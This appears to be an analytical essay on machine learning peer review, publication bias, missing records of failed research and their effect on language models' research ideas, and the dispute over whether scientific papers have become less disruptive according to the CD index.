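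The language processing community has pushed hardest against rejecting papers just because their results fall short of the state of the art. In *Reviewing Advice*, ACL's 2021 conference organisers told reviewers not to do this and admitted that some earlier reviewers had given low scores to any system that fell short. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for several of the field's conferences, now lists 17 shortcuts that reviewers should avoid, including "The results do not surpass the latest SOTA" (state of the art).

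It is unclear whether any of this changed behaviour. The organisers of ACL's 2023 conference still noted many complaints about reviews that criticised papers for things that were not weaknesses. Since October 2024, ACL Rolling Review has let authors report reviews that, for example, call a paper "not novel" without naming any earlier work. *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) describes a program that checks draft reviews. In a March pilot, the program flagged 209 comments in 120 reviews for faults such as vagueness. Reviewers then edited their drafts, which improved by the program's own measure. That version did not check for the state-of-the-art shortcut, but the version introduced in May 2026 does. Adding this check five years after ACL told reviewers to stop using the shortcut suggests the organisers still considered it a problem.

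More encouragingly, Oh found that the share of ACL abstracts mentioning the state of the art fell by about two fifths between 2021 and 2025, the steepest relative fall of the six conferences. The guidance may have contributed, but language processing researchers also changed what they worked on in those years, as large general-purpose models took over many of the tasks for which they had built specialised systems. Separating the two explanations would require counting reviewers' reasons for rejection before and after the guidance.

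### More submissions, less time for each

ICLR received 19,814 submissions for 2026, up 70% from 11,672 a year earlier, and its acceptance rate fell from 31.7% to 27.0%, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics*. ACL Rolling Review describes a "reviewing crisis" in which submissions grow far faster than the supply of reviewers. It received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, 38% of them from authors with no available publication record, and some were outright spam.

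ICLR (2026) reported in its retrospective on that year's reviewing that someone had exploited the submission website to collect and publish the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. Reports followed of collusion, threats and harassment that pressured reviewers to change their scores. The organisers reset every score to what it had been before authors replied to the reviews. This could hurt a paper like the student's, because authors can use their replies to persuade a doubtful reviewer that an unfamiliar question matters.

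The NeurIPS experiments give some reason to doubt that overloaded reviewers rely more on shortcuts and so favour papers with easily checked results. Submissions grew more than fivefold between 2014 and 2021, and Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that decisions had become noisier. But their experiment measured consistency, and reviewers who all use the same shortcut would agree more often. Cortes and Lawrence similarly warn that consistent decisions can still be wrong, and that inconsistent errors at least avoid shutting out the same kind of paper every time. The 2021 experiment also predates the growth in submissions in 2025 and 2026.

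Organisers have responded by limiting who can submit. For 2027, ICLR allows each author at most one submission that has no author qualified to review. From October 2026, ACL Rolling Review guarantees a review only if a qualified contributor vouches that the paper is ready for a leading conference, and it caps each author at 20 submissions, with at most 5 as first author. These rules weaken the case that benchmarks let outsiders compete on results alone, because an outsider with an excellent score may now also need the support of someone qualified. They may also reduce the advantage of writing many small papers, though a limit of 20 will affect few people.

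### From acceptance to a job

A few years after the student's paper is accepted, a hiring committee may look at her list of publications. Cortes and Lawrence worry that people now treat the number of papers at top conferences as a measure of a researcher's quality, and they note that companies have begun to use it in performance reviews. The number is especially unreliable early in a career, when good and bad luck have had little time to average out.

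If equally able students each submit six papers, and every paper has an independent 25% chance of acceptance, about 18% of the students will have no papers accepted and about 17% will have three or more. If they each submit twelve, the share with none falls to about 3%. Noisy reviewing therefore rewards people who write many papers, even when reviewers have no preference for modest ones. Benchmark papers are probably quicker to write, since the task, the data and the competing methods already exist. This seems a stronger reason to expect modest research than any hostility among reviewers, although nobody has measured the difference in writing time.

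The student can improve her chances by resubmitting. If each attempt has a 25% chance of success, three attempts give her a 58% chance of being accepted at least once. Of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014, 427 appeared in other venues. But each attempt can take months, during which someone else may publish on the same question.

The best evidence on whether risky research is worthwhile for scientists comes from other sciences. In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015) studied biomedicine and chemistry. They used the abstracts of published papers to build networks of chemicals that had been studied together. They counted a paper as innovative if it introduced a new chemical or a new link between chemicals, and as traditional if it returned to known ones. Innovative papers were rarer and more likely to have a high impact,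 but the extra reward did not make up for the risk of failing to publish. The researchers suggest that scientists who take such risks are gambling on an exceptional success, such as a major prize. They had to infer how often risky projects fail, because published papers do not show this.

In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) tracked citations to 1,056,936 research articles published in 2001 across all disciplines. They called an article novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to combinations that were harder to make. Novel articles took longer to gain recognition and were less likely to be among the most cited in the short term. They also typically appeared in journals with a lower impact factor (a measure of how often people cite a journal's recent articles) than expected.

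A committee that hires the student two or three years after her paper appears would judge it at the stage when novel work in other sciences looks worst. Novel work may do better early on in machine learning, because researchers post preprints at once and can adopt a useful idea within months. Wang and colleagues' measure would also work poorly in a field that publishes mainly at conferences, and a new combination of journals doesn't always involve a new question.

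## What the published record leaves out

Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans had to infer how often risky projects fail, because scientists seldom publish the failures. A language model that learns from papers therefore has little evidence about those failures either. *Context‐Stratified Mendelian Randomization*, a statistics paper developed with the help of AI, says in its note on AI in research that models rarely challenge prevailing assumptions partly because they have no access to the "failed ideas, rejected grants, and abandoned notebooks" from which scientists learn. On this view, a model's ideas are modest partly because its training text lacks a record of failures, and not only because of what is common in that text.

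### What a finished paper omits

Suppose the student with the new camera first guesses that its photographs are noisier than the classifier's training images. She retrains the classifier on noisy images, but this doesn't help. She then notices that the mistakes cluster in indoor scenes, drops the noise explanation, and finds that the camera renders artificial light in unusual colours. Her paper starts with the colour explanation, tests it and reports a clear result.

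Typical machine learning papers leave out null results, meaning tests that showed no effect. A record of one might save another researcher a few weeks, and thousands of them would show how often plausible ideas fail, which is hard to learn when nearly all published papers report success.

The paper also leaves out the order in which the student tried and dropped her ideas. Bisht and colleagues point out that researchers don't document this path even when it leads to a publishable result. Readers could learn from such a record when to abandon an explanation and how one question turns into a better one. The omission probably matters most for choosing problems, because her final question grew out of a mistaken one.

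She has also learned things she will never write down, for example that a sudden jump in accuracy often means test images have slipped into the training set. This kind of know-how would help a model judge which projects are feasible and which results to distrust, but it is also the hardest to recover. Bisht and colleagues cite the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued that people cannot put all such knowledge into words. If he was right, some of it would still be missing even if journals accepted every failed experiment. Bisht and colleagues suggest recording laboratory work on video with notes by experienced researchers, which they admit would be expensive.

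### How much publishing filters out

The main measurements come from outside machine learning. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) collects several. Fanelli (2012) analysed more than 4,600 papers from 1990 to 2007 and found that the share reporting positive results exceeded 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005.

That figure alone doesn't prove that negative results went missing, since researchers may mostly test ideas they already expect to hold. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) avoided this problem by starting from experiments the US National Science Foundation had funded, published or not. Researchers never wrote up roughly two thirds of the null results. Chauhan (2026) reports in *Dead Science Walking* that researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up a strong result than a null one, and 40 points more likely to publish it. Much of the loss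 therefore happened before any reviewer saw the work, so better instructions to reviewers could recover only part of it.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 Registered Reports, a format in which the journal guarantees publication whatever the result. The share of positive results was 96% in the ordinary papers and 44% in the Registered Reports. Researchers may choose the format for hypotheses they doubt, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole 52-point gap.

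Lee's one figure for machine learning comes from a narrow subfield. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids. Of these, 93% claimed to beat traditional numerical methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines, meaning rival methods too weak for a fair comparison. They concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning loses. Besides the missing failures, the weak baselines suggest that some of the successes a model would learn about from these articles were not real.

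Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, looked for the filter against null claims in both the literature and models' own ideas. They ran a classifier on the abstracts of about 39 million medical and social science papers from 2010 to 2025. On average, 74% of medical abstracts and 77% of social science abstracts contained no null claim. These shares were falling until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and then rose. Bao and colleagues attribute the reversal to language models, though timing alone can't rule out other causes.

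Bao and colleagues gave 26 models the background and central puzzle of recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and asked for hypotheses. Every model proposed null hypotheses, such as a claim that a drug has no effect, less often than the preprints' authors, who rarely did so. They suggest that publication bias is the cause, but did not test this.

Publication bias probably doesn't fully explain why the models proposed fewer null hypotheses than appear in the preprints. The human hypotheses also came from the literature, so a model that reproduced the literature's mixture should propose null hypotheses about as often. Preprints may contain more null hypotheses than journal articles, which would explain some of the difference. Bao and colleagues suggest that models compress their training data and weaken rare forms of reasoning, which would be partial mode copying.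 The finding may not apply to machine learning, because they deliberately excluded arXiv preprints.

### Whether records of failure improve predictions

Most of the direct evidence comes from chemistry, and Bisht and colleagues summarise three studies. In one, Raccuglia and colleagues (2016) trained a machine learning model on one laboratory's unpublished failed syntheses and used it to pick conditions for making new vanadium selenite compounds. The model's choices outperformed those of experienced chemists, which shows that the records a laboratory discards can be valuable. But measuring how much of the advantage came from the failures would require a second model trained only on the successes.

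Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues (2022) came closer to isolating the effect of the filter. They trained models on published reactions of four types, with 37,000 to 190,000 examples of each, and none of the models predicted outcomes well enough to be useful. The correlation between predicted and actual outcomes stayed below 0.5, and the average error was at least 15%, compared with about 5% for models trained on systematically varied experiments.

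The researchers then reproduced the literature's biases in training data to measure the effect of each. In one reaction type, almost 45,000 of 75,600 recorded reactions used the same reagent, and copying that imbalance raised prediction error by about 30%. Copying the literature's excess of successful reactions cut the correlation from 0.78 to 0.49, and the drop was larger when the training set was small. Adding a few thousand varied examples improved predictions substantially. Chemists' reliance on a favourite reagent would harm a model even if everyone published every failure, and it resembles machine learning researchers' reliance on a favourite dataset.

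Toniato and colleagues (2025) used a transformer, the type of network behind language models, trained on 396,145 reactions in US patents. It correctly predicted 52.9% of reactions in a target family. Further ordinary training on 22 successful reactions brought this to 54.9%, which they did not count as an improvement. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score, reached 58.6% with the same 22 successes and 748 artificially generated failures. With 220 successes instead of 22, ordinary training did better than reinforcement learning. So failures seem to help most when successes are scarce, as they may be for very ambitious research. However, the two approaches differed in training method as well as in data, so the failures may not explain the whole gain.

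All of these models predicted the outcome of an experiment that someone had already thought of. The studies suggest that failure records improve judgment about what will work, at least where each attempt fits a standard format, but they do not show that such records lead to better questions. An abandoned machine learning project is also much harder to record in a standard format than a failed chemical reaction.

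### Whether models give up refuted ideas

Bisht and colleagues conclude that a literature of successes cannot teach a model when to abandon a hypothesis. They cite Ding and Li's *Generative AI lacks the human creativity to achieve scientific discovery from scratch* (2025), which gave ChatGPT-4 a simplified version of a Nobel-winning discovery about how genes control other genes in bacteria. The model proposed experiments, and one of the researchers ran them in a simulated laboratory and returned the results.

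The task involved three bacterial genes called P, I and O. In the simulation, I and O each block the production of an enzyme that breaks down lactose, and P does nothing. In the textbook account, however, P helps to switch production on. The model proposed five hypotheses at once, including the textbook role for P, and designed 12 experiments in a single batch. The results did not support its claim about P, but it neither revised the claim nor planned another experiment. It scored 1 out of 4, and scored 1 again in a second run the next day. People who attempted the same task in a 1997 study averaged 1.67 and proposed an average of 14 hypotheses each.

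This evidence is thin. It comes from two runs of one April 2024 model, far behind the models of late 2026, and the human participants also averaged less than half marks. Ding and Li blame a lack of curiosity and imagination, and they did not test whether missing failure data caused the problem. The model's answer about P suggests that it may instead have relied on a well-known success over the results in front of it, in which case records of other people's failures might not have helped.

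Newer models have similar trouble. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied more than 25,000 runs of AI agents (models that use tools over many steps) across eight scientific domains. The agents used GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-120B or Claude Sonnet 4.5, all weaker than today's strongest models. In 68% of the reasoning records, the agent ignored evidence it had gathered, and in only 26% did it change a belief because a result contradicted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in the records, including those from its own runs, so these rates depend on its judgment. Some tasks were routine workflows in which there may have been little to revise, but agents still ignored evidence in 60% of the records from tasks that centred on testing hypotheses.

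Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents part of the record of an earlier run before they started a task. Records of failed runs barely changed success rates. Records of successful runs helped, but in the harder domains only when they were almost complete. Reading one failed attempt just before a task is very different from learning from thousands in training, but the result still gives some reason to doubt that access to failures will be enough.

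People cling to refuted ideas even though they have their own failures to learn from. *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that agents often settled on an early hypothesis and treated new evidence as support for it, and compares this to known habits of human learners. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies the same bias in the evidence that models choose to gather, and traces research on the bias in humans back to a classic rule-guessing task. Gaps in the training text are therefore unlikely to be the only reason models cling to refuted ideas.

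Later training and better procedures also seem to help. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) tested 12 models on games in which the player must discover a hidden rule. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, generally did better than the others, though none came close to optimal play. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), agents that only planned their work never stated a belief and then updated it against the evidence. Agents did so under a protocol that tied every change of belief to a piece of evidence. If instructions can bring out this behaviour, the models must have learned at least its outline somewhere, so Bisht and colleagues' claim that a filtered literature cannot teach it looks too strong.

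### What the position papers argue and what they measure

Lee argues for publishing failures because language models have made them easy to search, training on them would correct models' overestimates of how often experiments succeed, and AI reviewers need examples of failure to catch flawed papers. Lee acknowledges not having tested any of these claims.

Lee proposes two useful experiments. In the first, models would estimate how likely each of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials was to succeed, using only what was known when the trial began, to test whether they overrate the trials that failed. In the second, they would make the same estimates after reading about related successful trials, failed trials or both. Lee expects failures to help most when sorted by cause, because a null result may reflect a botched study rather than a fact about nature. Lee also concedes that a language model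 may not learn from records of failure what a senior scientist learns from years of failed attempts.

Chauhan's figures are rough estimates built from other people's studies. The "null result gap" is the share of hypotheses that a literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or survive replication. For psychology, Chauhan assumes that the literature presents 92% as successful and takes from a large replication project that 36% replicate, for a gap of 0.56. The estimates for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. Chauhan chose these fields because their replication records are unusually well documented, and warns that they are not representative. The gap is also not quite a measure of missing failures, because it would be large even in a field that published every null result alongside many false positives.

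Chauhan then argues that an AI research system makes the gap worse when it searches the literature, writes up what it finds and evaluates the result. The multipliers for these stages are 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which multiply to about 2.18. They weren't measured in a working system. Chauhan chose them with the size of biases in related studies in mind, and shows that setting all three to 1.1 still gives 1.33. That check is weaker than it sounds, because the definition requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the index can't fall below 1 even for a system that corrects the bias.

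Bisht and colleagues' section on data bias contains no measurements of its own. Their experiment addresses a separate question, how similar different models' hypotheses are. The three papers make a good case that the literature is filtered, but a much weaker case about how this filtering affects a model's research ideas.

### What machine learning records about its failures

Machine learning may have a better record of its failures than chemistry, because much of its work happens on computers and leaves a public trace. Many papers include an ablation table, which shows how a method performs with one component removed at a time. These tables record small failures, but only among close variants of a method that worked. Benchmark tables record far more losses, since a paper that claims the best result also lists the methods it beat. But those methods usually belong to other people, and the weak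 baselines that McGreivy and Hakim found show how unreliable such losses can be.

Some venues invite papers on negative results. Since 2020, language processing researchers have run a workshop on insights from negative results, and the NeurIPS workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better" has collected appealing ideas that didn't work. NeurIPS now also has a "Negative Results" heading for full papers. Together these produce few papers compared with the thousands of ordinary ones that the main conferences accept each year. Rejected papers on OpenReview are more numerous and come with reviewers' objections, but most of them also claim success.

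Code histories and experiment logs come closest to showing the path a project took. A public code repository can preserve every change, including code that researchers later deleted. But it rarely shows whether they deleted it because an idea failed or because they were tidying up, and many researchers upload their code only after the project ends. Logs can include more about what went wrong. In 2022, Meta released the logbook of its training run for OPT-175B, a large language model, including the hardware failures and restarts. Such a logbook contains some of the know-how that papers omit about keeping a training run going, but it doesn't explain how to choose what to train.

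Nobody seems to have measured how much of this material reaches training corpora. I suspect they contain many reports of small failures, such as a setting that lowered a score, and very few of large ones, such as a year spent on what turned out to be the wrong question.

### From missing failures to modest ideas

Leaving failed projects out of the published record would most directly make a model trained on it too optimistic about what will work, but it would also, less obviously, make the model less ambitious. Suppose, hypothetically, that researchers start 100 modest projects, of which 60 succeed, and 100 ambitious ones, of which 10 succeed, and that they publish only the successes. Half of the projects were ambitious, but only 10 of the 70 papers (about 14%) are. A model that copies this mix will therefore propose a smaller share of ambitious ideas than researchers try.

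The same literature makes ambitious projects look much safer than they are. Every published project worked, so a model that judged the odds from papers alone would overestimate the success rate of modest projects by a factor of 1.7 and of ambitious ones by a factor of 10. That should make the model more willing to propose ambitious projects. If failures were published too, the model would see many more ambitious attempts to imitate, but it would also learn that nine in ten of them fail. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

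Experience of failure does not obviously make people bolder either. Bao and colleagues asked 6,749 scientists to rate AI hypotheses derived from their own papers. Their willingness to adopt a hypothesis depended more on how likely it seemed to be true (coefficient 0.31) than on how novel it was (0.12). The preference for safe ideas was strongest in biology and medicine, which Bao and colleagues attribute to the high cost of failed experiments there. So a model that learned an experienced scientist's judgment from failure records might propose more realistic ideas, but not more ambitious ones.

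Models also no longer have to rely on published failures, because training on tasks with checkable outcomes already lets them learn from their own failed attempts. Lee cites a 2025 method by Sangyun Lee, Amos and Fanti that improves a generative model using failed attempts alone. Agents can also use their own failures without further training. In *EvoSCM* (2026), an agent keeps several causal explanations at once. When an experiment contradicts them, it derives rules about what they got wrong and revises them, which produced more accurate explanations than those of the baseline agents. However, no published study seems to have trained a model on failed research projects and then checked whether its proposals became more ambitious.

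Bisht and colleagues propose that AI systems register every hypothesis before testing it, so that the failures accumulate as training data. But a recorded failure can come from a flawed test. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that declared a hypothesis refuted because no model exceeded 85% accuracy on data the agent had generated itself, although an earlier version of that data had allowed 100%. The agent called it plausible that its data was harder than real data, but then dismissed the possibility. A model trained on that record would learn to avoid an idea that nobody had fairly tested.

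## Citation statistics: has science become less disruptive?

Researchers have used citations between published papers to estimate how far each one breaks with earlier work. This method misses ambitious projects that failed and were never published. The best-known estimate suggests that papers and patents have become much less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. If so, language models may be learning from an increasingly cautious literature. Researchers have argued about the estimate since it appeared in 2023, mostly over gaps in the databases behind it.

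### How the disruption index works

The estimate uses the disruption index, also called the CD index, which runs from −1 for work that consolidates earlier research to 1 for work that displaces it. Suppose the student publishes her paper on the new camera. Five years later, someone collects every later paper that cites hers or any work in its reference list, and counts three groups:

- *i* papers cite hers but none of its references.
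- *j* papers cite both hers and at least one of its references.
- *k* papers cite at least one of its references but not hers.

The index is (*i* − *j*)/(*i* + *j* + *k*). With counts of 6, 3 and 1, her paper scores (6 − 3)/10 = 0.3. The reasoning is that a paper that replaces earlier work makes that work less relevant, so later authors cite the new paper alone. When a paper builds on earlier work and confirms its value, later authors tend to cite both.

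An important paper can have a low score. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62 after five years, and Kohn and Sham's 1965 paper on calculating electronic structure scores −0.22, but both contributed to Nobel prizes. Scores also depend on the data. Lin and colleagues (2023) used a different database and gave the DNA paper 0.96, as quoted in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2025).

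*A Dynamic Network Approach to Breakthrough Innovation* (2012), an early test of the measure, tracked citations to the older patents that disruptive patents had cited. Before the disruptive patents appeared, these older patents received about as many citations as a matched group, differing by only 0.04 on average. Afterwards they received 0.33 fewer. This drop is partly true by definition, because a patent counts as disruptive when later patents cite it but not its references. The paper also found that disruptiveness was only modestly correlated with impact, so the index measures something other than the citation counts that some researchers use to train models.

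### The reported decline

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk published the estimate in *Nature* in 2023. They calculated the index five years after publication for about 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million patents from 1976 to 2010. The average paper's score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to about 0 in the physical sciences. The average for patents in computers and communications fell from 0.30 in 1980 to 0.06 in 2010.

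They also looked at wording, which does not depend on citations. Titles became less varied, and verbs such as "improve" and "enhance" displaced verbs such as "produce" and "determine". However, the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers grew greatly. According to INSEAD, the business school where Park works, more than 300 media outlets covered the study, and it came up in US congressional hearings.

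### Why a missing reference list gives a perfect score

Suppose the database is missing the reference list of the student's paper. The three papers that cite both her paper and one of its references now appear to cite only hers, so *i* rises from 6 to 9 and *j* falls to 0. The one paper that cites only a reference is no longer counted, because the database doesn't connect it to her paper. Her score becomes 9/9, or 1. Any entry without recorded references scores 1 once a later paper cites it, even if its contents are ordinary.

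A few entries that lack references can dominate an average, because each scores 1. In an invented example, papers with complete records average 0.02 every year. If 20% of the entries from an early year lack references, that year's average is about 0.22, and if only 5% from a later year lack them, the later average is about 0.07. The average falls by two thirds although the papers have not changed.

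Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, argued that this is largely what happened. They found that the charting software used in the 2023 study had dropped the highest scores from two charts without warning. Those charts left out 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a score of exactly 1, although the analysis included them. In SciSciNet, a free database from which Holst and colleagues took nearly 40 million papers, 97% of the papers that scored 1 had no recorded references. For patents, the share was 78%.

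Holst and colleagues then drew 100 of these papers and 100 of these patents at random, read the original documents, and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did cite earlier work. Entries without references were also more common in the early decades. When the researchers removed all papers and patents with a score of 1, the decline for papers almost disappeared and the decline for patents shrank substantially.

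Patents have a related problem, because the records behind the 2023 study start in 1976. If a 1980 patent cites ten older patents, eight of them from before 1976, the data will show only two. Later patents that cite any of the missing eight then appear not to cite the 1980 patent's references, which raises its score. A patent from 2005 has few references that old, so its score is more accurate. According to Petersen and colleagues, *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023) restored the older references and found a much smaller decline.

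Missing references in the later works also cause errors. *Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries* (2026), which compares patents from different countries, warns that the patents citing an invention need complete records. Otherwise a patent that cites both the invention and its predecessors can look as if it cites only the invention.

### How much of the decline remains

The 2023 study used a statistical model to adjust for changes in citation habits, such as longer reference lists. Holst and colleagues added one variable, marking entries with no references. For papers, this raised the share of the variation in scores that the model explained from 15% to 95%. Most of the variation in SciSciNet scores therefore reflected whether the database had recorded any references.

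Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, ran the critics' model on their own data and still found a decline. The table shows how far the average score fell in each version, from the mid-1940s to about 2010 for papers and from 1980 to 2010 for patents.

| Version | Fall for papers | Fall for patents |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averages, 2023 study | 0.36 in physical sciences, 0.48 in social sciences | 0.24 in computers and communications |
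| Holst and colleagues, model from the 2023 study | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Holst and colleagues, with the variable for missing references | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Park and colleagues, with the variable for missing references | 0.082 | 0.155 |

For patents, the two teams used the same database and found almost the same fall, but drew opposite conclusions from it. For papers, Park and colleagues used Web of Science, a commercial database, and found a fall twice as large as the other team did. Adding the extra variable removed about three quarters of the fall for papers in SciSciNet and more than half of the fall for patents.

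Park and colleagues stress that the remaining fall is highly statistically significant. With tens of millions of papers, however, even a tiny change would be significant, so the size of the fall matters more. They compare the remaining fall for papers, 0.082, with the gap between the average paper (0.040) and the average Nobel-winning paper (0.131), which is a reasonable way to show that the fall is not trivial. But the same comparison casts doubt on the original averages. The average physical science paper of 1945 scored 0.36, which at face value makes it far more disruptive than the average Nobel-winning paper. Missing references are a more believable explanation for that score.

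They also ranked papers by score and found that the average paper's percentile fell by 15.5 points between 1945 and 2010, after excluding entries that lack references. That is slightly more than the shift towards citing older work over the same period (13.2 points). Petersen and colleagues object to percentiles because most scores are close to 0, so a very small change in score can move a paper far up or down the ranking.

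The strongest reply to the critics is that their database, SciSciNet, is unreliable. Entries that score 1 make up 23.1% of SciSciNet but only 4.3% of the Web of Science data. Park and colleagues found 48 of the critics' 100 sampled papers in Web of Science. Web of Science had references for 45 of these, and the 2023 study had already excluded the other three. So the sample shows a fault in SciSciNet, but not that Web of Science has the same fault. INSEAD adds that one in five works in the critics' data is not research, and that the data include obituaries, book reviews and children's books.

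This does not fully answer the critics, who also found that the decline in the Web of Science data almost vanished when they dropped the entries that scored 1. That test is crude, since some of those scores may be correct. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* (2026), Holst says his team successfully reconstructed how the 2023 study had used Web of Science, while Funk says they did it improperly. Few outsiders can check, because Web of Science is not openly available.

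Park and colleagues also object in principle to leaving out works without references, because a truly new invention may have nothing to cite. Their examples include early biotechnology patents. But if the critics' sample of 100 patents is typical, such inventions must be rare among the entries without references.

### Comparing real citations with random ones

Both sides also tested the decline against chance. The 2023 study randomly swapped citations between papers while preserving each paper's number of references and citations and the years involved. It found that real papers were less disruptive than their randomised versions, and that the gap, measured in standard deviations, was growing.

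Holst and colleagues plotted the average score of the randomised networks and found that it fell almost exactly as the real network's did. Because random swapping creates no trend of its own, they concluded that the fall must come from something the procedure preserves, such as entries without references. They argued that the gap between the real and randomised networks, measured in standard deviations, had grown only because the standard deviations had shrunk.

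Park and colleagues replied that the procedure also preserves *k*, the number of papers that cite only a work's references, so similar trends prove little about missing reference lists. They repeated the test with a version of the index that leaves out *k*. The real average fell, while the randomised one stayed at about 1, the highest possible value, because papers that cite one another at random almost never share references. This comparison would look much the same whether or not the real decline was genuine, so the random networks do not settle the dispute.

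### What each side now concedes

The critique and the reply both appeared in *Nature* on 12 August 2026. The critics had softened their title, from calling dataset artefacts "the hidden drivers" of the decline in the 2024 preprint to saying that artefacts "can partially drive" it. In a statement from VUB, the Brussels university where most of the critics work, Vincent Ginis still maintained that nearly all of the reported decline disappears after correction, but added that this does not show that science is becoming more groundbreaking.

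Park and colleagues concede the charting error, which they say affected two panels of one figure and none of the calculations, but they do not concede that the decline is an artefact. On the published numbers, the original averages greatly exaggerate the decline. A smaller one remains after correcting for missing references, and its size for papers depends on the database used.

### Longer reference lists

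Even complete records would not make scores from different decades comparable, because authors now cite more. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970, 24 in 2000 and 51 in 2020. Petersen and colleagues call the resulting growth in citations "citation inflation" and rewrite the index to show its effect:

index = [(*i* − *j*)/(*i* + *j*)] ÷ [1 + *k*/(*i* + *j*)]

The first part always lies between −1 and 1, but *k* has no upper limit. In the student's case, the first part is 3/9 and the second is 1 + 1/9, which gives 0.3 as before. Now suppose authors start writing longer reference lists, so 21 papers instead of one cite her references but not her paper. Her score falls to 0.1, although the same nine papers cite her work in the same way.

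Petersen and colleagues tested the idea on simulated literatures that grew to 125,270 papers. When reference lists grew at a realistic rate, the average index fell by about as much as the 2023 study had reported. The average began to rise when they froze the lists at 34 references partway through. They also compared 18,644 articles from the journal *PNAS*, some of which had appeared in a longer, online-only format. The longer articles had 39% more references and scores slightly closer to 0, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference in scores.

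An analysis of 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015 found that disruptiveness rose after 2005, but by too little to matter. Park and colleagues point out that this period starts after the steepest part of the decline, and that the sample leaves out papers with fewer than 10 references, some of which may be disruptive.

A simpler measure, whether the score is above 0, avoids the problem with *k* because it depends only on whether *i* exceeds *j*. In a sample of 41 million papers, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the share scoring above 0 fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020. Longer reference lists could explain some of this fall too, because a paper with fifty references is more likely than one with seven to share at least one of them with the papers that cite it. Nobody seems to have shown how much of the fall would remain if reference lists had stayed the same length.

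### The inventory of 105 studies

*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 105 studies that bear on the question, the large majority of which found a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are three of its five authors, so the review is not independent, and some of its classifications favour their position. It counts the Holst preprint as finding a decline because the preprint's corrected model still has negative year effects. It also counts a 2024 paper in which Petersen and colleagues attribute the decline to citation inflation.

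Many of the studies also use the same data. About 20 used Microsoft Academic Graph, a large open database, and seven used SciSciNet, which derives from it. Wu and colleagues argue that the result does not depend on the data because it holds across databases, including SciSciNet. But when the critics used SciSciNet, Park and colleagues called its quality problems severe. If missing references inflate early scores in a database, every study that uses it will find a decline, so repeating the analysis adds little evidence.

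Other databases give different starting points. Spinellis (2023) used records from Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, and found that the average fell from 0.134 in 1945 to 0.001 in 2016. Yang and colleagues (2025) found a fall from 0.09 in 1950 to 0.03 in 2016. Both averages started much lower than those in the 2023 study, which were 0.36 or higher in 1945, but all of them ended near 0. The databases therefore disagree mainly about the early decades, when missing references are most common.

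Studies that use no citations are more persuasive on this point. Bowen and colleagues measured the disruptive potential of US patents from their text and found that by 2010 it had fallen to about a quarter of its peak. Bessen (2022) found that leading firms are now less than half as likely to lose their position to a rival as they were in the late 1990s. Other studies found declines among car models, Brazilian music and Japanese woodblock prints. Missing references cannot have caused any of these results. But the results concern very different things, and market leaders keeping their position is weak evidence about how ambitious scientific papers are.

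The Economist mentions separate evidence from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who concluded that technological progress in many industries has become more expensive each year. That could happen even if researchers were as ambitious as ever, because the remaining problems may be harder.

### Computer science and machine learning alone

Holst and colleagues repeated their analysis on 1,683,086 computer science papers from 1970 to 2010. Of these, 182,398 scored exactly 1, and 85% of those had no recorded references. The decline disappeared when the papers that scored 1 were excluded.

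Several studies of AI in the inventory disagree about recent years. In a conference paper, Tang and colleagues (2024) analysed 646,100 AI papers and found that average disruptiveness, measured in percentiles, fell steadily from 1950 to 2014, then rose sharply as deep learning became dominant. The newest papers in that sample had little time to collect citations, because they date from 2019 and the data come from Microsoft Academic Graph, which Microsoft stopped updating at the end of 2021. In a 2023 thesis, Van Zutphen used Web of Science and found that AI papers were still becoming less disruptive in the most recent years.

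Tang and colleagues (2024, *Journal of Informetrics*) also found a decline in disruptiveness across 665,000 papers by AI researchers from 1961 to 2023, using a measure based on the meaning of the text instead of citations. Cao and Cai (2026) found a noticeable decline over two decades in nearly all categories of AI patents. Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025) studied 143,000 AI researchers and found that those who moved from universities to companies later produced less disruptive work.

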